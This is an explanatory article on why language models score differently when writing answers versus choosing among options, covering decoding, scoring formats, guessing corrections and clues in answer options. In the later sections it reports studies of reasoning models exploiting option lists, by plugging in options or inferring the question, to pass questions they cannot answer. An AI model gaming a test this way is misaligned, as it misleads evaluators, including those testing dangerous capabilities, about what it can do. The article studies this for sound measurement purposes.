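# Gaps between what language models generate and what they choose among options

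## How language models are asked questions and how their answers are scored

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People usually test what a model can do by asking it questions whose answers they already know. They can ask it to write its own answer (generation) or to choose one from several options (selection). A model often does better at one than the other on the same question, and selection usually gives the higher score. The difference matters most when a decision depends on the score. For example, a company or government testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm may reach a different conclusion depending on the format of the test. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how a model turns a question into an answer and how a person or program then marks it.

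### From probabilities to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", a model might give "nitrogen" a probability of 0.6, "oxygen" 0.3 and "argon" 0.1 (these numbers are invented). A procedure called decoding turns these probabilities into text. It picks a token and appends it, the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

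Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it yields "nitrogen" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it yields "oxygen" in about three runs out of ten. The temperature setting, *t*, controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *t* = 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as *t* approaches zero, and all tokens approach equal probability as *t* grows without limit (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023).

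*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states explicitly that temperature does not change what a model knows. Temperature can still change the model's score. A single greedy run gets the atmosphere question right, while repeated sampling at *t* = 1 gets it right 60% of the time. Both results are valid, but greedy decoding gives one fixed output per question, while sampling estimates how the model performs on average.

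A base model, which has had only its first round of training, just continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. This instruction tuning makes the model answer the question and follow directions such as "reply with one letter". Developers then add safety training, in which they show the model the replies they want to dangerous requests or reward it for giving them. Often the reply they want is a refusal, a message that declines to help. Most test programs give a refusal no marks, just like a wrong answer, so a tester cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks knowledge or has been trained to decline.

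### One question in six formats

There are at least six ways to ask a model the atmosphere question. The guessing rates below are for four options or statements unless the table gives another number.

| Format | What the model sees | What it must output | Who or what grades it | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered multiple choice | The question and options A to D | One letter | A short program | 25% |
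| Likelihood scoring | The question with each candidate answer attached in turn | Nothing; the tester reads off probabilities | A short program | About 25% |
| True-or-false verification | The question and one proposed answer | "True" or "false" | A short program | 50% per judgment |
| Multiple response | The question and several statements | The letters of all the true statements | A short program, all or nothing | About 6%; roughly 2% to 6% with six options |
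| Short written answer | The question alone | A word or phrase | A second model holding a reference answer | Near zero |
| Long written answer | The question alone | A paragraph or more | An expert or a second model, with a rubric | Near zero for required points |

In the lettered version, the options might be nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and argon, and the three wrong ones are called distractors. The instructions tend to be blunt. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of how particular languages work, includes the line "Stop exactly after the letter." Models do not always comply, so even this format, the simplest, sometimes needs a second model for scoring. When the benchmark's program cannot find a letter in the reply, the second model reads the reply and works out which option it indicates.

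Likelihood scoring asks for no reply at all. The tester attaches each candidate answer to the question and adds up the log probabilities of the candidate's tokens. For a question *x* and a candidate *a*ᵢ, the score is

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where *j* runs over the candidate's tokens and each probability takes the earlier tokens as given. The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, so "carbon dioxide" starts at a disadvantage against "oxygen". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the usual repairs. One divides the total by the candidate's length. Another subtracts the log probability that the candidate has without the question, which removes the head start of common words. The blind-guessing rate of 25% is a little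 idealised for the same reason: a model that ignored the question would still lean towards short and common answers.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of likelihood scoring. In the cloze version, the question does not include the options, so the model is never shown them together. The lettered version lists the options and scores only their letters. A hybrid lists the options without letters and scores their full text. Papers often report cloze scores as multiple-choice results, although the cloze version does not test selection in the ordinary sense. Biderman and colleagues ran several older open models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, using both the cloze and lettered versions. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% in the cloze version to 81.3% with lettered options, while GPT-NeoX-20B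 fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, hardly better than guessing. Weaker models seem able to have some of the knowledge but still fail to match it to a letter. Qian and colleagues likewise found the cloze version more informative for small models and the lettered version increasingly competitive for larger ones.

Likelihood scoring is indirect, but it gives meaningful results on base models and spares the tester from extracting a letter from a paragraph of text, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) explains. The method prevents the model from writing out reasoning before it answers. Many current models owe much of their accuracy to such reasoning, though preventing it once looked like an advantage. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a mathematics test, used likelihood scoring for models with downloadable weights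 but had to use written replies for closed ones, so the two groups were tested somewhat differently.

In verification, the model judges a single proposed answer, as in "Most of Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen. True or false?" Random guessing gets half of these judgments right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter form, in which the model judges each option separately and passes the question only if it accepts the right one and rejects all the others. With four options, a model that guesses "true" half the time passes (1/2)⁴ of the questions, or about 6%. One that guesses "true" a quarter of the time passes about 10.5%. Scoring each judgment separately would be a mistake here, because a model that always answered "false" would get 75% of them right without passing any questions.

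A multiple-response question shows all its statements together. A question about the atmosphere might include the statements that nitrogen is the most abundant gas, that oxygen is the second most abundant, that argon is more abundant than carbon dioxide, and that carbon dioxide makes up more than a tenth of the atmosphere. The first three are true, and the model earns the mark only if it chooses exactly those three. Four statements allow sixteen possible answers, so a random answer is correct about 6% of the time.

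With more options, the score expected from guessing depends on the guessing strategy. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, includes 588 questions with six options each. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to tick, and then which ones, answers a question with *K* right options correctly with probability 1/6 × 1/C(6, *K*), where C(6, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* options out of six. This averages 1.7% over the questions. A guesser who always ticks two options, the most common number of right options, scores 2.9%. *CyberSOCEval* gives these two figures as the expected range, but always ticking a single option would score about 5.7%, because by the benchmark's own count 201 of the questions have only one right option.

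For a short written answer, the model receives only the question. It might reply "nitrogen", "N₂" or "mostly nitrogen, about 78%". In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. Recent models do this about as consistently as human graders. Chandak and colleagues stress that matching differs from asking a model to judge a reply without a reference answer, because that judge has to work out the correct answer itself. Guessing earns almost no credit unless the question limits the possible answers, as a yes-or-no question does.

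Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can make it ambiguous, because many questions rely on their options to show what kind of answer the examiner wants. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) removed the options from 100 questions written for medical licensing exams, and a panel of physicians judged 29 of them too ambiguous to mark. For example, without its list of five lab tests, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers instead of one clear one.

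A long written answer needs a broader question, such as "Describe what Earth's atmosphere consists of". An expert or a model grades the answer using a rubric, a list of points that the answer must and must not contain. The rubric might require nitrogen as the main gas, a share near 78% and oxygen in second place, and forbid naming carbon dioxide as a major component. Someone who guesses will rarely include the required points. But a blank answer avoids everything the rubric forbids, so it would earn 25% if these four points counted equally. The score possible without any knowledge therefore depends on how the rubric is written.

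Because the floors differ so much, the same raw percentage means different things in different formats. A common correction, which Qian and colleagues include among their options, rescales a score *y* against the guessing rate *b*:

$$r = \max\left(0, \frac{y-b}{1-b}\right)$$

A raw score of 70% becomes 60% on four-option questions and 40% on true-or-false judgments, and stays at 70% for written answers, where *b* is zero. The formula assumes that a model scores *b* when it does not know the answer. This is optimistic, because clues in the options can raise a model's score well above *b* even without the question.

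### Why multiple choice became the standard

Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace multiple choice to the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which Frederick Kelly published in 1915 because he was concerned that teachers' marks were unreliable and slow to produce (other accounts differ by a year). One question asked children to draw a line around the fruit with the thinner peel, apples or oranges. Two years later the US Army built its Alpha test for recruits mostly from questions of this type. The review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* notes that people generally find recall harder than recognition, whether they are healthy or have memory disorders. When Mee and colleagues assigned 71 matched questions to medical students at random in one format or the other, an average of 80% of answers were correct in multiple choice and 65%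 in short answer, though 13 questions were easier without the options. Blind guessing explains little of the difference, because the least popular wrong option attracted only about 1% of students. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students. Scores for written answers were lower in five groups, but so much higher in the sixth that the overall difference is significant only when that group is excluded. The format affects students' ranking less than their scores. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, cites a meta-analysis in which scores in the two formats correlated at 0.92 when the questions matched. Language models may not behave the same way as people.

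Testers of language models adopted multiple-choice questions for much the same reasons as schools, and also because written answers are hard to score automatically. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A right answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A program that looks for an exact match rejects "N₂" when the reference answer is "nitrogen". Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the runs of words that two texts share, so a sentence denying that nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere would score well against one asserting it. Human graders can tell the difference, but they are slow and expensive. In one exam study that Hift cites, marking the open answers cost 300 times as much as marking the multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems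 because any two testers who read the same letter will give the same mark.

Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching became trustworthy only with recent models as graders, and that it would have been much less convincing two years earlier. They also found that, across 17 models and two benchmarks, generating and matching written answers cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options. The models typically worked out an answer first and, if it was not listed, started again or went through the options one by one. Answer matching still requires the reference to list every right answer when a question has several distinct ones. No such list is possible for a translation or a summary, so graders need a rubric instead.

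## Defining and measuring the gap

The format gap is a model's selection score minus its generation score on matched items, meaning the same questions asked with and without options. For *N* questions, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the model chooses the right option on question *i* and 0 if it does not. Let *g*ᵢ be 1 if it writes a right answer to that question and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - g_i)$$

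A model that chooses the correct option on 80 of 100 questions and writes a correct answer to 65 of the same 100 has a gap of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A positive gap here means the model scored higher when choosing, but some papers subtract the other way, so readers need to know which format scored higher to interpret a reported gap. Both scores must come from the same questions because multiple-choice and written tests usually ask different things, and a lower written score may only reflect harder questions.

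### Choosing, checking and self-checking

Researchers also use the word "gap" for comparisons that do not involve choosing among options. In verification, the model judges a single candidate that may be wrong, whereas selection involves several candidates, one of which is known to be right. In self-improvement research, a model trains on its own filtered answers. This training helps only if something can separate the good answers from the bad ones, and researchers call the benefit of that filtering the generation-verification gap. The term also appears in work on factual knowledge, such as *The Future of Facts* (2026).

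*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this gap through two accuracies. For a question *x* with right answer *y*\*, the model writes *n* answers, and a rule *f* picks one of them:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = P(y = y^*), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) = P\big(f(x, y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}) = y^*\big)$$

The gap is positive when the picked answer is right more often than a single written answer. This differs from the format gap because the *n* candidates may all be wrong, in which case even a perfect selection rule can't pick a right answer.

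The rule can also be a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer and requires no judgment by the model. Suppose a model writes the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Over many samples, the right answer almost always wins the vote, so accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100%. The generation-verification gap is then close to 60 points, although the model never checked anything. If the most frequent answer were wrong, voting would make the result worse.

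Negative gaps occur in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports relative gaps for models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one verification method, the gap was +7.5% for the version of Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and −6.1% for the version with 14 billion. When the larger version reasoned step by step before judging, its gap was +1.8%, so the sign can depend on how the tester asks for the judgment. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models often fail to recognise right solutions and turn them into wrong ones when revising. These figures do not measure how well a model would choose from an examiner's list.

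### Which task is harder

Chandak and colleagues compare selection with verification by imagining a perfect solver for each, a method borrowed from the theory of computation. A perfect verifier can also select, by checking each option in turn and picking the one it accepts, so verification is at least as hard as selection. But a perfect selector is only guaranteed to work when one of its options is right, so it has no way to reject a wrong answer presented alone. Selection is therefore strictly easier than verification.

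Whether generation is harder than verification depends on how many right answers exist. If there is only one, a perfect generator can verify a candidate by writing its own answer and comparing the two. A verifier can also generate, but only by testing strings until it accepts one, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. So when the answer is unique, generation is at least as hard as verification, and it is harder under the standard assumption that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find (P ≠ NP).

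Generation gets easier when there are many right answers. If *A* of the *S* possible strings are right, random guessing needs about *S*/*A* attempts to find one. Verification does not necessarily get easier. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. Other large sets of answers can be easy to check. Chandak and colleagues give the example of odd numbers, which anyone can recognise from the last digit.

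Selecting an answer is not always easier than generating one, even in theory. When a question has several correct answers, a model that always generates a correct answer may still be unable to select the correct option. For example, when asked to name a noble gas in Earth's atmosphere, it might always write "argon". If the options are neon, oxygen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, that answer does not identify neon as the correct one.

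These arguments concern perfect solvers, and a real model may have learned one task better than another. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested Qwen models of several sizes on all three tasks, using MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Selection scores were clearly the highest. Verification scores, in the strict form described earlier, were close to generation scores, though smaller models were worse at verifying. By their selection scores, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both tests, but even the 32-billion-parameter models wrote correct answers to only about 60% of the questions.

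### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses raise selection scores and so widen the gap. The correction from the previous section, with the guessing rate set at 1/*k* for *k* options, rests on a simple picture of test-taking. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is *y* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives

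$$p = \frac{y - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A recent test shows how much the correction can matter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and gave the questions to 18 models. A panel of five models graded the written answers against the reference answers by majority vote. Eleven of the 18 models had also taken the multiple-choice version. Chen reports only their raw scores; the corrected columns below come from applying the formula to those scores.

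| | With options | With options, corrected | Without options | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 models | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Highest score | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The raw gaps are nearly equal, but guessing could explain about three quarters of the average gap and only about a fifth of the gap between the highest scores. Even if the highest scores in the two formats came from different models, the model that scored 0.91 with options scored at most 0.77 without them, so its gap after correcting for guessing is at least 0.11.

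Guessing also bears on Chen's main finding, which is about questions that every model gets wrong. Without options, all 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions for which Chen had a complete set of graded answers. With options, there were no such questions. Chen concludes that the format, not the subject, determines whether models fail together. This is true in a limited sense, but a large group of models will rarely all guess wrong. If 18 models knew nothing and guessed independently, they would all miss a four-option question about 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸). The lack of shared failures in multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that any of the models knew the answers.

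The standard correction works only if the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Often the model knows enough to rule out some options, and then the correction removes too little, as it does when the options contain clues. If the model could always narrow the choice to two, the guessing rate would be 1/2, and the top score of 0.91 would correct to 0.82. That is still above 0.77, so some gap remains. The same assumption would reduce the mean of 0.66 to 0.32, far below the 0.51 that the models achieved in writing, so it cannot describe all of them well.

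The correction for guessing can also remove too much. A model with a firm misconception picks the same attractive distractor every time and never benefits from luck, but the formula still deducts points for lucky guesses. A rough check is whether wrong answers spread evenly over the distractors, as blind guesses would, or cluster on one, as misconceptions would. By this check, the correction would have been a poor fit for the medical students in the trial by Mee and colleagues.

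Researchers use other adjustments for different questions. For example, *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which studies models with some of their parameters removed, divides each drop in accuracy by the largest drop possible in that format.

### What averages hide

Two formats can give similar averages while the model succeeds on different questions. In the MATH experiment, Chandak and colleagues found that one Qwen model scored about 50% on strict verification and about 52% on written answers. Yet the two results agreed only modestly from question to question, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A two-by-two table makes such disagreement visible:

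| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option chosen** | *a* | *b* |
| **Wrong option chosen** | *c* | *d* |

The format gap equals (*b* − *c*)/*N*, where *b* is the number of questions the model gets right only when choosing among options, *c* is the number it gets right only when writing an answer, and *N* is the total number of questions. Questions with the same result in both formats cancel out. Among 100 questions, the gap is 15 points when *b* = 15 and *c* = 0, and also when *b* = 30 and *c* = 15. In the first case, the model chose correctly on every question that it got right in writing, while in the second, it chose incorrectly on 15 of them.

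Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, provide a real example. Their benchmark tests models that take sound as input, on recordings from ten minutes to more than two hours long. It has 1,080 questions that appear both with four options and in open-ended form. Other models grade the open-ended answers with a rubric and give each a score from 0 to 1. For five commercial models, Huang and colleagues counted a written answer as right at 0.8 or above and as wrong at 0.2 or below. They set aside the 39% of cases in between. The rest divide as follows, as percentages of all cases:

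| | Written answer right | Written answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option chosen** | 21% | 19% |
| **Wrong option chosen** | 6% | 15% |

The models chose correctly 68.6% of the time and earned a mean rubric score of 47.6%, but these averages don't show how often a model's choice and its written answer disagreed. In the table's clear cases, a model that had chosen the right option was almost as likely to write a wrong answer as a right one. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the model chose the wrong option but wrote a right answer.

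The table also provides a test of the guessing correction's assumption that models either know an answer or guess blindly among four options. Blind guessing would produce one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones, so the 15% of cases that were wrong in both formats would imply about 5% that were right only in multiple choice. The actual figure is 19%. Blind guessing is probably too low a baseline here, because GPT-5.4 answered 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without hearing any audio. That success rate would imply about 10%, which still leaves nearly half of the 19% unexplained. The assumption also can't account for the 6% of cases that were right only in writing, because a model that knows the answer would also choose it.

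Individual questions show both kinds of disagreement. One question asks when a customer's testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. Given four times to choose from, all five models correctly chose 08:12. Without the options, none of them gave that time, and their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44. Two quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial but gave the wrong time. On a question about summarising a recording, all five wrote the right answer without the options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

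Huang and colleagues also measured how well a model's choice predicts the quality of its written answer. They compared each question where a model chose the right option with each question where it chose a wrong one. The written answer was better for the correctly chosen question in 65% of these pairs, with ties counted as half. If the choice carried no information about the written answer, the figure would be 50%. Models can also rank differently on the two tasks. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash in selection (74.5% to 66.2%) but lower in writing (50.8% to 54.4%).

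### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

Some measures ask whether a model agrees with itself, whatever the right answer is. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often such contradictions occur. The obvious method is to show a model its own answer and count how often it approves, but a model that approves everything would score 100%. They therefore asked for a deliberately wrong answer in some cases, or showed the model's answer beside an alternative in random order. Let *r*ᵢ be the verdict that would fit what the model was asked to write in case *i*, and *v*ᵢ the verdict it gives. Consistency is the share of cases in which they match:

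$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = r_i]$$

GPT-4 averaged 76% and the smaller Alpaca-30B averaged 60%, while random verdicts would score 50%. Half of the tests behind these averages used true-or-false or yes-or-no verification, and the other half used a choice between two options.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B only on the cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, without telling it which answers were right. With step-by-step reasoning allowed on two tasks, consistency rose from 65% to 94% after three rounds. Accuracy mostly improved as well, but a consistent model can still be wrong, because it can write a wrong answer and then approve it. On one arithmetic task, consistency rose from 82% after the first round to 97% after the third, while the accuracy of the written answers fell from 63% to 48%.

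Consistency covers only answers that the model actually writes. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, wanted a measure that covers other candidates too. For each candidate answer *A*, they compute two log-odds, which are logarithms of the ratio between the probability of an outcome and the probability of its alternative:

$$\ell_G = \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{question})}{1 - P(A \mid \text{question})}, \qquad \ell_V = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question}, A)}{P(\text{No} \mid \text{question}, A)}$$

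Here ℓ_G reflects how likely the model is to begin its answer with the candidate's first token, and ℓ_V reflects how strongly it endorses the candidate when asked. The measure is the correlation between the two over many questions and candidates. For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B endorsed the statement that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". It also gave "fruit" the highest probability as the next word for olives but denied that olives are fruit.

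The olive example is a contradiction, but the poodle example may not be. A model that assigns a high probability to "dog" has little left for "mammal", even though both are true. Competition between true answers can therefore produce a low correlation even when the model has no conflicting information.

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to make the scores agree, using pairs of candidates and adjusting the model to endorse more strongly the one it was more likely to write. This raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On word categories such as the poodle example, Gemma's correlation rose from 76 to 94 with little effect on accuracy. On trivia questions, its correlation rose from 19 to 57, but its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 100 if the right answer were always the model's most likely one, fell from 52.8 to 9.6. The Llama models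 in the study lost little accuracy on the same questions. A developer who reports a smaller gap should also report both accuracies, because the gap can close when a model gets worse.

### Differences in grading and wording

Even on matched questions, part of a gap can come from how testers mark the answers. In Chen's test, the number of questions that every model failed was 3 of 79 when only one of the five judges had to approve an answer, 10 when a majority had to, and 19 when all five had to. Testers can also misread which letter a model chose. An early version of Chen's program looked for the first letter in each reply and misjudged models that wrote long replies, in one case by 26 percentage points, which is larger than either raw gap in the GPQA-Diamond test.

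Rubrics may also require more than multiple choice does. In the audio benchmark of Huang and colleagues, the direct answer has a weight of 1 and each supporting detail a weight of 0.5. A reply with the right answer but neither of two supporting details scores 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, while the same knowledge would get full marks in multiple choice. To estimate the effect of format alone, a tester can score only the direct answer and check a sample of the grading by hand, as Chandak and colleagues did in their comparison of formats.

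The other difficulty is that removing the options can make a question ambiguous. Two researchers on Chandak's team reviewed all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and agreed on only 126 that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer. A model can give a defensible answer to one of the other 72 and be marked wrong because it does not match the reference. Chen reports no filter of this kind. Since the excluded questions make up 36% of the set, ambiguity could in principle account for the whole 15-point fall in the average.

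Unclear questions probably do not account for the whole gap. On the 126 clear questions, Chandak and colleagues still found that scores fell by more than 20% when they removed the options, although they tested older models than Chen did. Filtering out unclear questions also changes which subjects the test covers. In MMLU-Pro, it removed many questions on law, psychology and history and kept more of those with numerical answers. A gap measured on the remaining questions may not hold for subjects in which good answers are harder to define.

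## Correct choices made from clues in the options

A list of options contains information that the question alone does not. The list always includes the right answer, and the wrong answers are often noticeably wrong. A model can therefore pick an answer it could not have written, which is one reason selection scores can stay above generation scores even after correcting for blind guessing.

### Ways to find the answer in the list

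A model that cannot name the gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere may still be able to rule out argon and carbon dioxide as too scarce. On a question with four options, eliminating those two raises its chance of picking nitrogen from 25% to 50%. Ruling them out takes real knowledge, but that knowledge alone would earn no marks if the question required a written answer.

A model can also consistently choose the right option without recognising that the others are wrong, by picking whichever seems least wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested seven models, now old, on general and medical exam questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every ordering of the options, then asked it to judge the options one at a time. On the general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the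 right answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o rejected 73%. A tendency to answer "true" may explain some of this, but the models also often failed to choose "none of the above" when it replaced the right option. GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%.

Sometimes the right option looks different from the rest. One school science question asks how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the four options without the question. It chose the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

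A model can also infer the question from the options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. *BenchMarker* counts only the first route as a flaw in the test, since the second amounts to answering the original question.

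Models do sometimes infer the missing question from the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, asked Llama 2 70B to write the question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the model wrote an answerable question and chose the right option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original. None matched word for word, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. In the 2025 study, three newer models did much better. When they tried to infer the question on ARC, the school science test, they recovered the original in 83% of the cases where they chose correctly and only 9% of those where they chose wrongly.

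In mathematics, a model can work backwards from the options. To find *x* such that 2ˣ + *x* = 37, given the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can try each one and find that 5 works, since 32 + 5 = 37. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, call this "plug-and-chug". A model that miscalculates the answer as 4.8 can also get the question right by picking 5, the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found that picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, got a question right with options and wrong without them.

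### Training a model on the options alone

To measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column below rescales their results to correct for random guessing.

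| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Score from options alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 87% | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27 |
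| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46 |

On MMMU-Pro, the model received only the answer options, without the image or the question. Some questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, can also be answered from their options alone.

Two of these benchmarks were meant to reduce such clues in earlier ones. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out gave high scores, so a later version has only one wrong option per question. The trained model still reached 83% on it. GoldenSwag consists of HellaSwag questions selected because seeing only the options helped models less, but a model trained on those options scored higher than on HellaSwag itself. The selection had reduced the clues that untrained models used but left others that a model could learn.

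Using language models to write distractors seems to have made the right answer easier to identify from the options alone. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the additional wrong ones. The rescaled score from options alone rose from 19 to 34, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. A likely reason is that the right answer and most of the distractors now come from different sources, so differences in length, vocabulary or precision can reveal the answer. HellaSwag also combines human-written answers with model-written distractors, and it had the highest options-only scores in *Artifacts or Abduction*.

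Mixed authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU produced by YourBench, a system in which a model writes the question and all of the options from a document. The document supports the right answer, but the model has to invent the wrong ones, and the classifier may be detecting that difference. The comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is not perfectly controlled, because the makers of MMLU-Pro also removed easy questions. Balepur and colleagues audited MMLU-Pro with automated judges and found that the new distractors lowered accuracy but included implausible options and some additional correct answers. Implausible options are easy to eliminate, and a second correct answer can cause a knowledgeable model to be marked wrong.

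Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds on the share of questions that can be answered from the options alone, since a better classifier might find more clues. The rescaled scores are the safer estimate of that share, but neither set measures how much an ordinary model relies on clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options.

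Ordinary training on multiple-choice questions might teach some of the same patterns. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that such training mainly raised multiple-choice scores and hardly changed how often a model answered the same question correctly in all four formats they tested. The models may have learned to use clues in the options, but they could also have learned other skills specific to multiple choice.

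### Reasoning models

Reasoning gives a model more chance to compare options, try them out and guess at a missing question. The evidence that models do this depends on whether they can see the question. In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models the options alone, with and without reasoning, on three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, but giving the smaller GPT-5 Mini more time to reason barely helped it. In their written reasoning, models recalled facts, eliminated options and inferred questions, but they also justified choices by superficial cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. Superficial cues were more common when the model failed. The written reasoning may not show how a model chose, though it passed several consistency checks.

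The effect is much larger when the question is visible too. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, both with options shown before the reasoning and with no options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options, and reasoning models gained even more. Part of this advantage may come from grading, because a program marked the written answers, which had to be numbers or expressions it could parse. Lucky guesses explain only a little of the advantage. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct answers to 77% of the questions, and guessing at random among four options on the rest would raise that to 83%. Nearly all of the reasoning models exceeded 90% in multiple choice.

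Raman and colleagues also had models reason about the question before seeing the options, then choose immediately once the options appeared. Scores under this procedure tracked written performance well. The procedure does not work for most reasoning models, because they start reasoning again when they see the options. The Qwen3 models are an exception because a tester can switch off their reasoning for the second step. They gained more from seeing the options early than any non-reasoning model did. This comparison provides stronger evidence than the options-only tests, because the models had the question in every condition and only their access to the options changed.

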